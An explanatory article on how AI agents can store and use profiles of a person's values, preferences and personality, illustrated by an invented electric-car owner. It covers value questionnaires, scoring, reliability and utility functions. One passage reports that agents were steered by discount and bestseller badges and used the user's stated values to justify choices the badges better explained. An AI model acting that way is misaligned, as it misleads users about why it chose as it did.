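# Machine-Readable Profiles of Human Values, Preferences and Personality for AI Agents

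## What a machine-readable profile of a person contains

A machine-readable profile is a stored description of one person that software can read and act on. Retailers and advertisers have kept crude ones for decades, but AI agents have made them more important. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as comparing energy tariffs, booking travel or answering mail. Most are built around a large language model, a system that learns from text to produce text. The instructions people give an agent leave much of the decision open. "Book me a flight" does not specify how much an hour of travelling time is worth, so the agent has to decide. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four web-browsing agents on shopping and house-hunting tasks without giving them any information about the user, and the agents leaned towards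 cheap or popular options. A profile is an attempt to replace such defaults with the person's own standards.

A profile contains values, preferences and traits, which people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. A value is a broad aim that guides a person across situations, such as security or independence. A preference ranks one option above another, possibly only under stated conditions. A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way, such as conscientiousness. Someone who says they "like to save energy" could be describing any of the three.

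### Lena's car

Lena, an invented person, owns an electric car, and an agent chooses when it charges and which energy tariff she pays. She cares a good deal about protecting nature and about security, which for her includes having a car ready when someone in the family needs it. She prefers charging after midnight to charging as soon as she gets home, so long as the battery reaches 60 per cent by seven in the morning. She is also conscientious. She plugs the car in every evening and reads her bills.

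Lena's concern for nature is a value. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and differ in importance. Its list of ten includes security and universalism, which covers protecting nature. Most people would endorse most of the ten, so "Lena values nature" carries little information unless one knows what she would give up for it. A value entry doesn't mention particular things such as cars, but it has to show how important each value is to her relative to the others.

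The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparison, such as Lena's ranking of midnight above early evening. To record it, a profile needs the two options, which one she prefers and her condition about seven o'clock. The profile must also allow for missing comparisons. If Lena knows which of five tariffs she likes best, she has no reason to rank the other four. She could fill some gaps with a minute's thought, so the agent can ask about those. She could fill others in more than one way, so asking may create the preference rather than uncover it. A few may never be filled, because she cannot put a small saving and a small risk of being stranded on one scale.

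Preferences depend on context often enough that a schema without conditions would misdescribe people. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember the way users like to be helped, gives a rough idea of how often. Its users are based on characters from the television comedy *The Office*. In 18 of the 56 pairings of a user with an aspect of the assistant's behaviour, the user had one setting for work and another for private life. Scripted characters are weak evidence about real people, though the pattern is familiar.

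Lena's habit of plugging the car in every evening reflects a trait, conscientiousness. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, 2014) distinguishes traits, which describe a person, from values, which motivate them. A person with the trait of creativity does creative things, while a person who values creativity may or may not. Lena's conscientiousness lets an agent predict that the car will be plugged in at midnight, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to charge the car then.

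Now suppose Lena prefers midnight partly because she believes that night-time electricity is the cleanest. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates beliefs (what a person takes to be true) from both values and preferences, and the distinction matters when the facts change. If solar farms make noon cleaner than midnight, her value and trait stay the same, but her preference should change once she learns this. An agent that has only her preference will keep charging at midnight. An agent that has only her value can work out that noon is better, but it can't infer the 60 per cent. Her trait alone would support neither choice.

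Personality traits alone would tell an agent rather little about a person's values. *PACIFIC* (2026) proposes traits as a compressed summary from which an agent could predict what a user wants without searching a year of conversations. Its experiment raised the number of preferences in a model's input from 5 to 25, drawn from a mixture of traits, and the paper concludes that the extra material overwhelmed the model. That is a good argument for short profiles, but a weaker one for building them from traits, because most traits and values are only loosely related. Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies and estimated all 50 correlations between five broad traits and Schwartz's ten values. Only two, agreeableness with benevolence (0.61) and openness with self-direction (0.52), exceeded 0.5 after correction for measurement error. Even a correlation of 0.61 leaves over 60 per cent of the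 variation in benevolence unexplained, and emotional stability had no dependable link with any value. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) also found a difference in stability in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Over two years, a person's more important values tended to be more stable, whereas the strength of a trait made little difference to its stability.

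An agent also cannot derive every preference from a value. Lena may like short messages for no deeper reason. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) required preferences with no deep value behind them, and obtained them by prompting a model to list pairs of opposite tastes in AI agents.

Agents handle values and preferences differently. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran 14 tasks on copies of well-known shopping, travel, restaurant and property sites. They put a value, a preference or nothing about the user into the prompt, and kept 427 usable runs. Agents given a value mostly began by interpreting it. For example, one that was told the user valued tradition decided to look for family-owned or long-established cafés. Agents given a preference usually went straight to the matching filter or search term. Interpretation left room for other things to influence the agents' choices. When the pages carried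 discount and bestseller badges, GPT-4o finished its value tasks in 2.6 steps on average instead of 5.86, and agents sometimes used the language of the value to justify a choice that the badge explained better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the step counts may not hold for newer ones. The contrast between values and preferences is also not entirely clean, because three of the six "values" (frugality, convenience and innovation) are not among Schwartz's ten, and frugality as a value is very close to "cost savings" as a preference. The experiment mostly isolates the effect of stating an aim abstractly or concretely, which is still useful to know when designing a profile.

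### Instrument, schema, file format, protocol

Recording any of this takes an instrument, a schema, a file format and a protocol, which people often lump together as "the format". An instrument is a published questionnaire or test with fixed items and scoring rules. Yun and colleagues used one with 57 items, three for each of 19 values in a later, finer version of Schwartz's list. A schema specifies which fields a profile has and what each may contain. Lena's schema, for instance, includes a field for universalism that holds a number and a date. A file format specifies how those fields are written as characters on a disk. JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields, is a common choice, but the same schema could use another. A protocol specifies how programs request, send and change profile data, such as how a tariff-comparison site requests Lena's charging conditions and how her agent withholds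 the rest of her profile. The Human Context Protocol is a proposed protocol for carrying a person's preferences between AI systems.

Two programs that share a schema, file format and protocol can still misinterpret each other's data, because the meaning of a score depends on the instrument that produced it. Parks-Leduc and colleagues describe two questionnaires for the same ten values. Answers on the Schwartz Value Survey run from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), while answers on the Portrait Values Questionnaire run from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all). A raw universalism score of 2 therefore means mild interest on the first and strong attachment on the second.

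A program can convert scores from one values questionnaire to the scale of another, but it cannot correct for differences in what they measure. Parks-Leduc and colleagues found that 29 of the 50 correlations between traits and values differed significantly depending on which questionnaire researchers had used, and concluded that the two do not measure entirely the same thing. For example, "wisdom" counts towards universalism in the survey but has no counterpart in the portraits. A schema that omits the questionnaire's name and version therefore loses information needed to interpret the scores.

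### Adapting, acting and answering

What counts as a good profile depends on what software does with it, and there are three main uses.

The mildest use of a profile is adapting to a person. Lena's agent might explain a new tariff as a monthly sum in pounds because that is how she reads her bills, while a neighbour gets the price per unit. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that such differences are legitimate disagreements about what counts as help, and that training on averaged ratings erases them. Success here means that the person finds the help more useful. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP mostly tests whether a model reproduces what a user wrote or chose, rather than whether it helps them.

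An agent goes further when it acts for a person, for example by switching the tariff. It can also answer in their place. If a network operator surveyed households about slower charging, the agent might fill in the form as Lena. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives each role its own test. A model that acts for someone ultimately succeeds if that person feels well served. When it stands in as them, the test is fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what they would actually say or do. Fell adds that a personal agent often does both, acting for its user by standing in as them.

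The two tests can require different behavior. If asked about slower charging, Lena might honestly tick "neither support nor oppose". A faithful stand-in has to tick the same box, but an agent in charge of her car has to choose how to charge it tonight. Fell built agents for 12 people in the United Kingdom around decisions about home energy, then gave the people and the agents the same new scenarios separately. Some of the people chose "neither", but the agents never did.

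Feeling well represented was poor evidence of fidelity. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, yet the match in direction between person and agent ranged from nearly none to complete. Fell interprets this gap cautiously, because people have few settled views on unfamiliar questions and their own later answers are not a fixed truth to score against. The gap is still a reason to be wary of using satisfaction as the only test of an agent that acts. Lena cannot see the tariffs her agent passed over, so the test should also include outcomes she can check, such as whether the car was ready at seven and what the month cost.

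### From person to profile and back

Seven steps lead from Lena to her profile and then to her car: elicit or infer, score, encode, share, condition, act and update. Fell's study is a close real-world parallel for most of them.

Eliciting an entry means asking the person questions. Fell's participants filled in a 21-item values scale and a ten-item personality inventory, and answered questions about their homes and attitudes. Inferring an entry means having software derive it from what someone says or does, as when Yun and colleagues had a model extract values from a month of casual chat. Scoring turns answers into numbers by the instrument's rules, usually by averaging the items that belong to one value or trait. Fell skipped this step and gave the raw answers to GPT-5, which encoded them as a few paragraphs of prose addressed to "you". Lena's profile could equally be a file of numbered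 fields. Sharing passes all or part of the encoded profile to whichever program needs it.

Conditioning means supplying the profile to a model so that it shapes the model's output. In *MAPLE* (2026), a design for agents with memory, the system looks up the stored preferences relevant to the current question and adds them to the model's input as structured text, with an instruction to apply them. The model then generates its response. The lookup is the hard part. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem how to tell the attributes that matter for a decision from those that merely describe the user. For example, Lena's taste in music is irrelevant to her tariff, but her sister's due date may be relevant.

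After the agent acts, the result is used to update the profile. Gârbacea distinguishes explicit feedback, such as corrections and ratings, from implicit feedback, such as how a user edits a draft, and says the main difficulty is separating a stable signal from temporary noise. If Lena overrides the midnight start on one Tuesday, she could have a new preference, or she might just have a dentist's appointment.

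A fault at one step often shows up several steps later. One of Fell's scenarios proposed slowing down car charging when renewable generation is low. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people who objected worried about needing the car, sometimes urgently, while the agents cited benefits to the grid. Fell's interviews had never covered car charging, so the agents had no entry about it, and where they lacked such detail they tended to appeal to their "core values". A better model might have guessed more accurately, but the gap arose at elicitation, and one interview question about people's mornings would have been a more reliable fix.

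### How far to trust an entry

An entry is declared if the person stated or confirmed it, and inferred if software derived it from what the person said or did. Lena's 60 per cent rule is declared. If her agent concludes from three tariff changes that she "cares more about price than about carbon", that entry is inferred. The profile should record an inferred entry's provenance, meaning where it came from, when, and how certain it is, because without that record it soon becomes impossible to tell a guess from an instruction.

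When a person confirms an inferred entry, it becomes a declared one, but it may still be false. Fell's participants corrected their descriptions mostly by toning down praise, and some hesitated to do even that. One read that he was environmentally responsible and remarked that "whether I really am is another matter", but a less scrupulous person would have accepted the description.

Reliability and validity are two further terms from psychological testing. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If Lena answers the same questionnaire two weeks apart and nothing in her has changed, any difference between the two scores is error. An agent can hardly be expected to match her answers more consistently than she does herself. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it claims to capture, and a highly reliable measurement can still lack it. The charger's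 log shows the same start time however often one reads it, but it may be worthless as a measure of Lena's concern for nature, because the manufacturer could have set the timer to midnight.

*Validation of ELA and Mathematics Assessments* (Herman and Choi, 2012) points out that a school test may suit one use and not another, and the same is true of profiles. Suppose that before Lena had an agent, she charged at six every evening because she was tired and wanted the job done. The log is good evidence of what she would do if left alone, so an agent answering in her place should use it, but an agent acting for her might serve her badly by copying that habit.

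## Questionnaires that turn values and traits into scores

A habit such as Lena's old six o'clock charging can mislead an agent about her aims, so psychologists usually measure values by asking people about them. They most often start with the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of measures used in different countries, found his model in 34 articles and another approach to values, moral foundations, in ten.

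### The circle of values

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives values from three requirements of human survival: the needs of the body, coordination between people, and the welfare of groups. Since these requirements are universal, people everywhere should recognise the same values, even if they rank them differently.

Earlier theorists had also drawn up lists of values, but Schwartz added the claim that the values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, as a parachute jump serves stimulation and hedonism. Pursuing one value usually gets in the way of those on the opposite side. The circle has two main axes: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) versus conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) versus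 self-enhancement (power and achievement). Neighbouring values blend into one another, so the number of values to distinguish is a matter of convenience. The original theory has ten, and the refined version has 19. The refined version suits an energy agent because it splits universalism into tolerance, concern for other people and care for nature, and only care for nature has much to do with charging a car.

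*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the predicted circular order of 19 values on 53,472 people. It mapped the values so that two lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. With all groups pooled, the values fell in exactly the predicted order. When the groups were mapped separately, all 49 matched the pooled pattern on one of the map's two dimensions, but only 40 matched it on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on the second dimension.

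The circle also predicts how values relate to things outside the questionnaire. If a behaviour or attitude goes with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Correlations for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, reported by Borg and Bardi (2016) in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, show this pattern clearly. Self-rated religiosity correlated 0.30 with tradition. In one direction, the correlations fell through conformity (0.12), security (0.11) and power (−0.04) to hedonism (−0.18). In the other, they fell through benevolence (0.02) and self-direction (−0.13) to hedonism again.

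These are tendencies across many people, and one person may still care about values on opposite sides. Lena puts both security and self-direction near the top. She wants the car to be ready, and she wants to make the decisions herself. An agent that guarantees a full battery by making every decision for her would serve only her desire for security.

### From 57 answers to 19 scores

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which Yun and colleagues used, measures the values in the refined theory with 57 items, three for each value. Each item is one sentence about an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire never uses the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch defend this indirect method by arguing that many people have never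 put their values into words but can recognise them in somebody else. Four of the six answers express some similarity, because people tend to see holding values as desirable and would otherwise cluster at the top of the scale.

Scoring takes two steps. The three answers for a value give its raw score, which is their mean. The centred score then subtracts the person's own average answer:

centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

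Lena's 57 answers add up to 228, so her overall mean is 4.0. Three of her values come out as follows.

| Value | Her three answers | Raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 5, 5, 6 | 5.33 | +1.33 |
| Self-direction of action | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
| Care for nature | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +0.67 |

Because every value has the same number of items, the 19 centred scores add up to zero. Lena's three add up to +3.00, so the other sixteen average about −0.19. A negative score means she gives the value less weight than her average, though she may still think it important.

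Neighbouring scores in the table are also close. If Lena had answered 5 instead of 4 to the last nature item, care for nature would have tied with self-direction, so an agent has little basis for treating the order of those two values as settled.

### What centring discards

Centring removes a person's average response level from their scores. Suppose another respondent, Omar, answers every item one step lower than Lena. His raw scores are all one point lower than hers, but their centred scores are identical. Whether this is an improvement depends on why his answers are lower.

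Schwartz argues that people use response scales differently. Some give high ratings whatever the question, so in his view the overall mean mostly reflects a habit of answering. He also holds that values affect behaviour through trade-offs, so questionnaires should measure how important each value is relative to the others. Borg and Bardi think it premature to discard the mean routinely, because a person who rates every value low may not be guided much by values. In their European sample, the overall mean correlated 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centring, which subtracts each person's mean from their ratings, cut the correlation between the value of self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11.

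These correlations don't settle the matter, because several of the well-being questions were rating scales on which a habit of agreeing would raise the answers, and that habit could have produced part of the link. The overall mean also correlated, more weakly, with self-rated health (0.14), which people rated from very bad to very good. *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (Rudnev, 2021) examined the opposite risk, leaving the common component in ("ipsatization" means taking it out). The official scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

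A profile can avoid the dispute by storing the overall mean next to the centred scores. Adding Lena's mean of 4.0 to her centred score of +0.67 recovers the raw 4.67. An agent choosing between her aims would normally use the centred scores, and other software can use the mean when the overall level matters.

### Comparing one person with another

Centred scores show what a person puts first, but they are less suited to comparing how much different people care about something. If Omar's raw score for nature were 5.0 and his overall mean 5.2, his raw score would be higher than Lena's 4.67, but his centred score would be −0.2, lower than her +0.67. We could conclude that nature ranks higher among Lena's values than among Omar's. To conclude that she cares more about it in absolute terms, we would also have to assume that his higher ratings are only a habit.

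Comparing scores across languages and cultures also depends on what psychologists call measurement invariance, which has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same values in every group. Metric invariance adds that a given increase in how strongly people hold a value raises their answers by the same amount in every group. This lets researchers compare how values correlate with other things and how groups rank the values. Scalar invariance adds that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average in every group, which researchers need before they can safely compare mean scores between groups.

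Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance across all 49 groups for three of the four broad divisions of the circle. The fourth, self-enhancement, came close after they adjusted the model. None reached scalar invariance, so they declined to publish norms, which they said would mislead. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier tests of the 21-item form used in the European Social Survey could separate only seven of the ten values across countries, and even those seven did not reach scalar invariance.

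In about half of the groups, people also did not clearly separate achievement, dominance over people and control of resources. The fit was worse in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where people are struggling. Their explanation is speculative, but a profile with three separate scores for these values would be less well supported in those countries. Results for a single translation can be better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the Chinese version to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all 19 values consistently.

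This matters when software has to identify what is unusual about Lena, for instance to choose entries for a short profile, but her own agent doesn't need it to rank her aims. As a rough guide, Schwartz and Cieciuch published the spread of the group averages. For the middle group, the centred average was 0.28 for personal security, 0.60 for self-direction of action and −0.11 for care for nature. Lena's scores are higher by about 1.05, 0.40 and 0.77, respectively. She ranks self-direction above nature, but nature distinguishes her more from other people, and an agent built on average behaviour is more likely to get it wrong. The comparison is crude because most of the groups were convenience samples and the spread between groups is a poor guide to the spread between individuals.

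### Do the items agree with one another?

The usual check on a scale is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to items for the same value go together. It runs up to 1, and Schwartz and Cieciuch accept anything above 0.60 for a value with three items. If k is the number of items and r their average correlation, then for items with a similar spread of answers

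alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises as items are added, even if the new items are no better than the old ones. The average alpha for personal security was 0.58, which with three items implies an average correlation of about 0.32 between items. Twelve items of the same quality would give an alpha of 0.85, and two would give 0.48.

Schwartz compares his four questionnaires. The minutes show the range in which 90 per cent of respondents finish. The alphas are averages over the ten broader values, with the lowest and highest alphas in brackets.

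| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes | Alpha for the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 (0.54–0.71) |
| PVQ21 (European Social Survey) | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 (0.41–0.70) |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 (0.47–0.75) |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 (0.62–0.84) |

The PVQ-RR takes no longer than the 40-item form because each item has one sentence instead of two, so there is little reason to prefer the older form for a new profile. The PVQ-RR's 19 narrower values are less consistent, averaging 0.72 in the same comparison.

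The 19 scales differ widely in reliability, which the averages don't show. In the 49-group study, reliability passed 0.60 in only 16 groups for personal security and in only four for humility. By contrast, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* found an alpha of 0.87 for care for nature among university students, the highest of the 19. Lena's largest score therefore comes from one of the less reliable scales, and her smaller score for nature from one of the most reliable. If a profile lists the scores without their reliability, an agent may put more trust in the less reliable one.

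A scale with a low alpha can still be useful. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that humility, which lies between restraining oneself and putting others first, may be too mixed for any set of very similar items to capture, and that its scores can still predict attitudes and behaviour. A high alpha can result from repetitive items, since answers to three near-paraphrases of one sentence would agree almost perfectly but cover very little. Alpha is also calculated from a single sitting, so it doesn't measure whether Lena would answer the same way next month.

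Shorter forms exist for people who won't answer 57 items. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes versions with ten and 20 items, developed on 38,049 people and checked on another 29,143. The short forms reproduced the pattern of correlations found with the 40-item questionnaire. That is good evidence for research on groups, where errors in individual answers largely average out. Those errors don't average out in a profile of one person. With a single item for each value, one misread sentence can change a value's rank, and alpha cannot be calculated.

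### Traits and moral foundations

The dominant model of personality traits, the Big Five, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). The second Big Five Inventory, BFI-2, measures each trait with 12 short descriptions, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half of the 12 describe the opposite of the trait, so scoring subtracts those answers from 6 before averaging all 12. Someone who ticks "agree strongly" throughout scores 3, the midpoint, on every trait. Trait scores therefore need centring less than value scores from the PVQ-RR, which has no reversed items.

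A habit of agreeing can still distort results. Borg and Bardi cite a study of people with little formal education in which the five traits did not emerge from the raw answers but emerged very clearly once the researchers subtracted each person's mean. A questionnaire may therefore need different handling even for two people who share a country and a language.

The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which Fell's participants answered, has two items per trait, each rated from 1 to 7. For conscientiousness, Lena might give 6 to "dependable, self-disciplined" and 2 to "disorganized, careless". The second answer is reversed to 8 − 2 = 6, so her score, the average of the two, is 6. Soto and John reported alphas above 0.8 for all five BFI-2 traits, whereas Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann reported TIPI alphas from 0.40 for agreeableness to 0.73 for emotional stability. Gosling and his colleagues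 chose each pair of items to cover a broad trait, which lowers alpha, but two items still give little information about one person.

Licences matter to anyone who wants to build a questionnaire into an agent. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of over 3,000 items with ready-made scales for the Big Five. Anyone may use or change the items and scales, even in a commercial product. The licence on Schwartz's repository rules out commercial use and altered versions.

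HEXACO is a six-trait model of personality with 60-item and 100-item questionnaires. Its sixth trait, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. The other five resemble the Big Five, but some traits with the same name are defined differently. Agreeableness in HEXACO includes being slow to anger, whereas Big Five questionnaires usually treat a quick temper as part of neuroticism. A score such as "Agreeableness: 3.8" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which model it comes from.

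The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is narrower and measures what a person treats as relevant to right and wrong. Its 30-item form has six items for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to moral judgement, and in the other half they rate how much they agree with a moral statement. A second version from 2023 has 36 items and replaces fairness with equality and proportionality, so an old fairness score has no direct counterpart. An agent that picks charities or drafts letters to a politician might need these scores, but one that charges a car rarely will.

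### How well scores predict behaviour

Value scores correlate modestly with what people report doing. In Borg and Bardi's European data, tradition had the strongest correlation with attending religious services, at 0.27, and hedonism had the strongest with meeting friends, relatives or colleagues, at 0.21. Centring the scores hardly changed either correlation. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in attendance. If both measures followed a bell curve, somebody above average on tradition would have about a 59 per cent chance of being above average on attendance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

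These are also favourable cases, because attendance is a long-run habit with an obvious connection to tradition. Whether Lena will accept a later start this Tuesday depends on many things that no values questionnaire covers. Schwartz deliberately leaves context out of his instruments, and he notes that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. Researchers can change the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family. An energy agent could do the same for decisions at home, but it would then have to check the altered questionnaire again.

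*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compared how well questionnaires from seven models predicted helping others, mental health and environmentally friendly behaviour in 271 students. Four of the seven were too unreliable to analyse. Of the other three, the PVQ-RR was the best predictor. This supports choosing it over its competitors, although a student sample is a narrow test.

Similarity in trait scores only weakly predicts similarity in judgements. *TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave 241 people and 200 language-model agents the same trait questionnaires, including a ten-item Big Five form. People and agents then placed ideas on scales, such as rating a large party between "leaving early to rest" and "meeting people". Pairs with the most similar trait scores gave more similar answers than random pairs, but the effect was small (0.27 standard deviations of the paired differences).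 Separate scores for traits and decision-making styles explained more than a single overall similarity score. A profile should therefore keep these scores separate rather than reduce them to a "type".

Such scores are best used as weak starting assumptions. If all an agent knows is that Lena rates nature well above her average, it can reasonably show her the greener tariff first, but the score alone doesn't justify switching her to it.

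### What a stored score must carry

A stored score needs to include the direction of its scale as well as the questionnaire's name and version. On the PVQ-RR, 6 marks the portraits most like the respondent, but on the European Social Survey's version it marks those least like them, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends inverting that version's answers before scoring. If a program mistakenly inverted Lena's PVQ-RR answers, her score for nature would change from 4.67 to 2.33, her overall mean would become 3.0, and her centred score for nature would change from +0.67 to −0.67. Her other centred scores would change sign too, and the result would look like an ordinary profile of somebody with the opposite priorities. Documentation isn't always reliable enough to prevent such mistakes. Schwartz's own comparison of his questionnaires numbers the lowest portrait answer 0, whereas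 Schwartz and Cieciuch number it 1.

The same questions can be scored in different ways. GESIS scores ten values from the 21-item form, while *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* merged tradition with conformity and scored nine. The grouping of values into broader categories also varies. Schwartz and Cieciuch count humility towards self-transcendence and face (protecting one's public image) towards conservation, whereas *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* puts humility under conservation and face under self-enhancement. The same answers to the 57-item form can therefore produce different conservation scores.

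Scores also depend on the software's default settings. *Computing Personal Values Scores* (Corbelli, 2024) documents a free package for scoring several Schwartz questionnaires, though not the PVQ-RR. Centring is on by default, but one setting turns it off. The package also skips missing answers by default, so a score may be based on fewer items than the full scale contains.

Questionnaires also change over time. *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes* (2025) reports that the European Social Survey's scale has gone from 21 items to 20, with shorter, gender-neutral wording. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The order of values is expected to stay much the same, but the data to confirm this had not been collected when the paper was written.

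An interpretable record of Lena's scores would look something like this:

| Field | Lena's entry |
|---|---|
| Instrument and version | PVQ-RR, 57 items, 19 values |
| Language | English, female wording |
| Date answered | 14 September 2026 |
| Answer scale | 1 = not like me at all, 6 = very much like me |
| Scoring rule | mean of three items minus mean of all 57; no answers missing |
| Overall mean | 4.0 |
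| Comparison group | none |
| Scores | personal security +1.33; self-direction of action +1.00; care for nature +0.67; and 16 more |

"None" is a valid entry for the comparison group, because the score of +0.67 is relative to Lena's other answers. If the file gave a percentile, it would have to name the people she was compared with. It also helps to keep the 57 original answers, so that a program can recompute the scores if someone later finds a mistake in the rule or prefers another grouping. But these answers are more personal data than most agents need, so it is better to store them locally than to send them with the scores.

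### Why an importance score is not an exchange rate

Lena's centred score for personal security is exactly twice her score for care for nature, but this doesn't mean that security is worth twice as much to her, so an agent has no basis for multiplying each tariff's merits by these scores. The ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero, which in a centred score is Lena's own average. Her raw scores from the same answers have a ratio of 1.14, and the ratio would be 1.18 if the questionnaire had numbered its labels from 0 to 5.

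Even a scale with a natural zero would not give an exchange rate, which is how much of one thing a person would give up for a given amount of another. The item "It is important to her to care for nature" specifies no quantity of carbon dioxide, and the security items specify no probability of an empty battery. Lena can rank security first and still gladly accept a tiny risk of a half-charged car for a large cut in emissions. The rate also changes with what she already has. Going from 20 to 60 per cent charge by seven in the morning matters a great deal to her, but going from 60 to 100 may hardly matter, and her security score is the same in both cases.

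Some instruments do put amounts into the question. In the social value orientation measure, included in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, people choose between ways of assigning points to themselves and a stranger. Each choice shows something about how they trade their own gain against the stranger's, but the measure covers only that trade-off. For Lena's car, the agent would have to ask about her own options in their own units, such as whether she would accept the car being 40 per cent charged on two mornings a year in return for cutting its emissions by a tenth.

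## Formal languages for preferences

An agent can use Lena's answer to such a question only if her profile stores it in a form that software can compute with. The simplest form is a ranking, which lists options from best to worst. If Lena ranks five tariffs, the agent can choose her favourite, or the next one down if the supplier withdraws it. The ranking doesn't show how much better one tariff is than another, or where a new one would belong. A full ranking also assumes that she can compare every pair, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

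The number of comparisons needed to rank options grows quickly with the number of options. Five tariffs can be ordered in 120 ways and each comparison has two possible answers, so finding Lena's order can take seven comparisons. Five yes-or-no features combine into 32 options, which no method can guarantee to sort in fewer than 118 comparisons. Other forms need fewer questions because they assume that her preferences have some structure.

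### Weighted scores

An additive utility function gives each option a single number:

U(x) = sum of w_i u_i(x_i)

Here x_i is the option's level on attribute i (such as its price), u_i turns that level into a score from 0 to 1, and w_i is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose Lena's agent compares two ways of charging her car by scoring each on cost, readiness (how soon she could drive off) and carbon. Higher scores are always better for her.

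| | Cost | Readiness | Carbon | Usual total | Total before an early start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge now | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Charge overnight | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Usual weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Weight before an early start | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | | |

On a normal evening, the score for charging now is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, well below the score for overnight charging. Before an early start, readiness matters much more to her, so charging now becomes the better option.

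Unlike scores from a values questionnaire, these weights are exchange rates. Weights of 0.5 for cost and 0.2 for carbon mean that moving from the worst cost to the best is worth two and a half times as much to Lena as moving from the worst carbon level to the best. The weights therefore depend on which levels count as worst and best. If the agent extended the cost scale to include a very expensive tariff but kept the weight at 0.5, it would act as though each pound mattered less to her.

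With three attributes, two trade-off questions are enough to fix the weights. The agent needs a few more to learn the shape of each score, such as how the step from 20 to 60 per cent charge compares with the step from 60 to 100. The weights don't need to be very precise. If cost and carbon keep their ratio of five to two, the decision changes only when the weight on readiness rises above about 0.52.

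Adding up scores is correct only if the attributes don't interact. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines a basic version of this condition, called preferential independence, in which a person ranks the levels of one attribute the same way whatever the levels of the others. An additive function needs a stronger version. Lena's attributes interact when she has an early start, so her profile needs two sets of weights and a condition for switching between them.

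### Hard constraints

In an additive function, a large enough gain on one attribute makes up for any loss on another, so a cheap enough tariff could outweigh a flat battery. Lena's rule that the battery must reach 60 per cent by seven is a hard constraint, which rules out any option that breaks it. An agent can apply her constraints first and then score the remaining options.

A constraint takes one statement to express, but people rarely mean one without exception. If Lena gets home at five in the morning with an empty battery, the agent cannot satisfy the constraint and needs to know what she would accept instead. A soft constraint avoids this problem by attaching a number to each breach, but those numbers reintroduce the trade-offs.

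Constraints can be compact. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that condensed over 800 preferences about data sharing into 17 rules. The paper represents each preference as a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval) and turns numbers near the ends into prohibitions and permissions. A program can follow such rules without weighing preferences against each other, but the rules no longer record how strongly the person felt.

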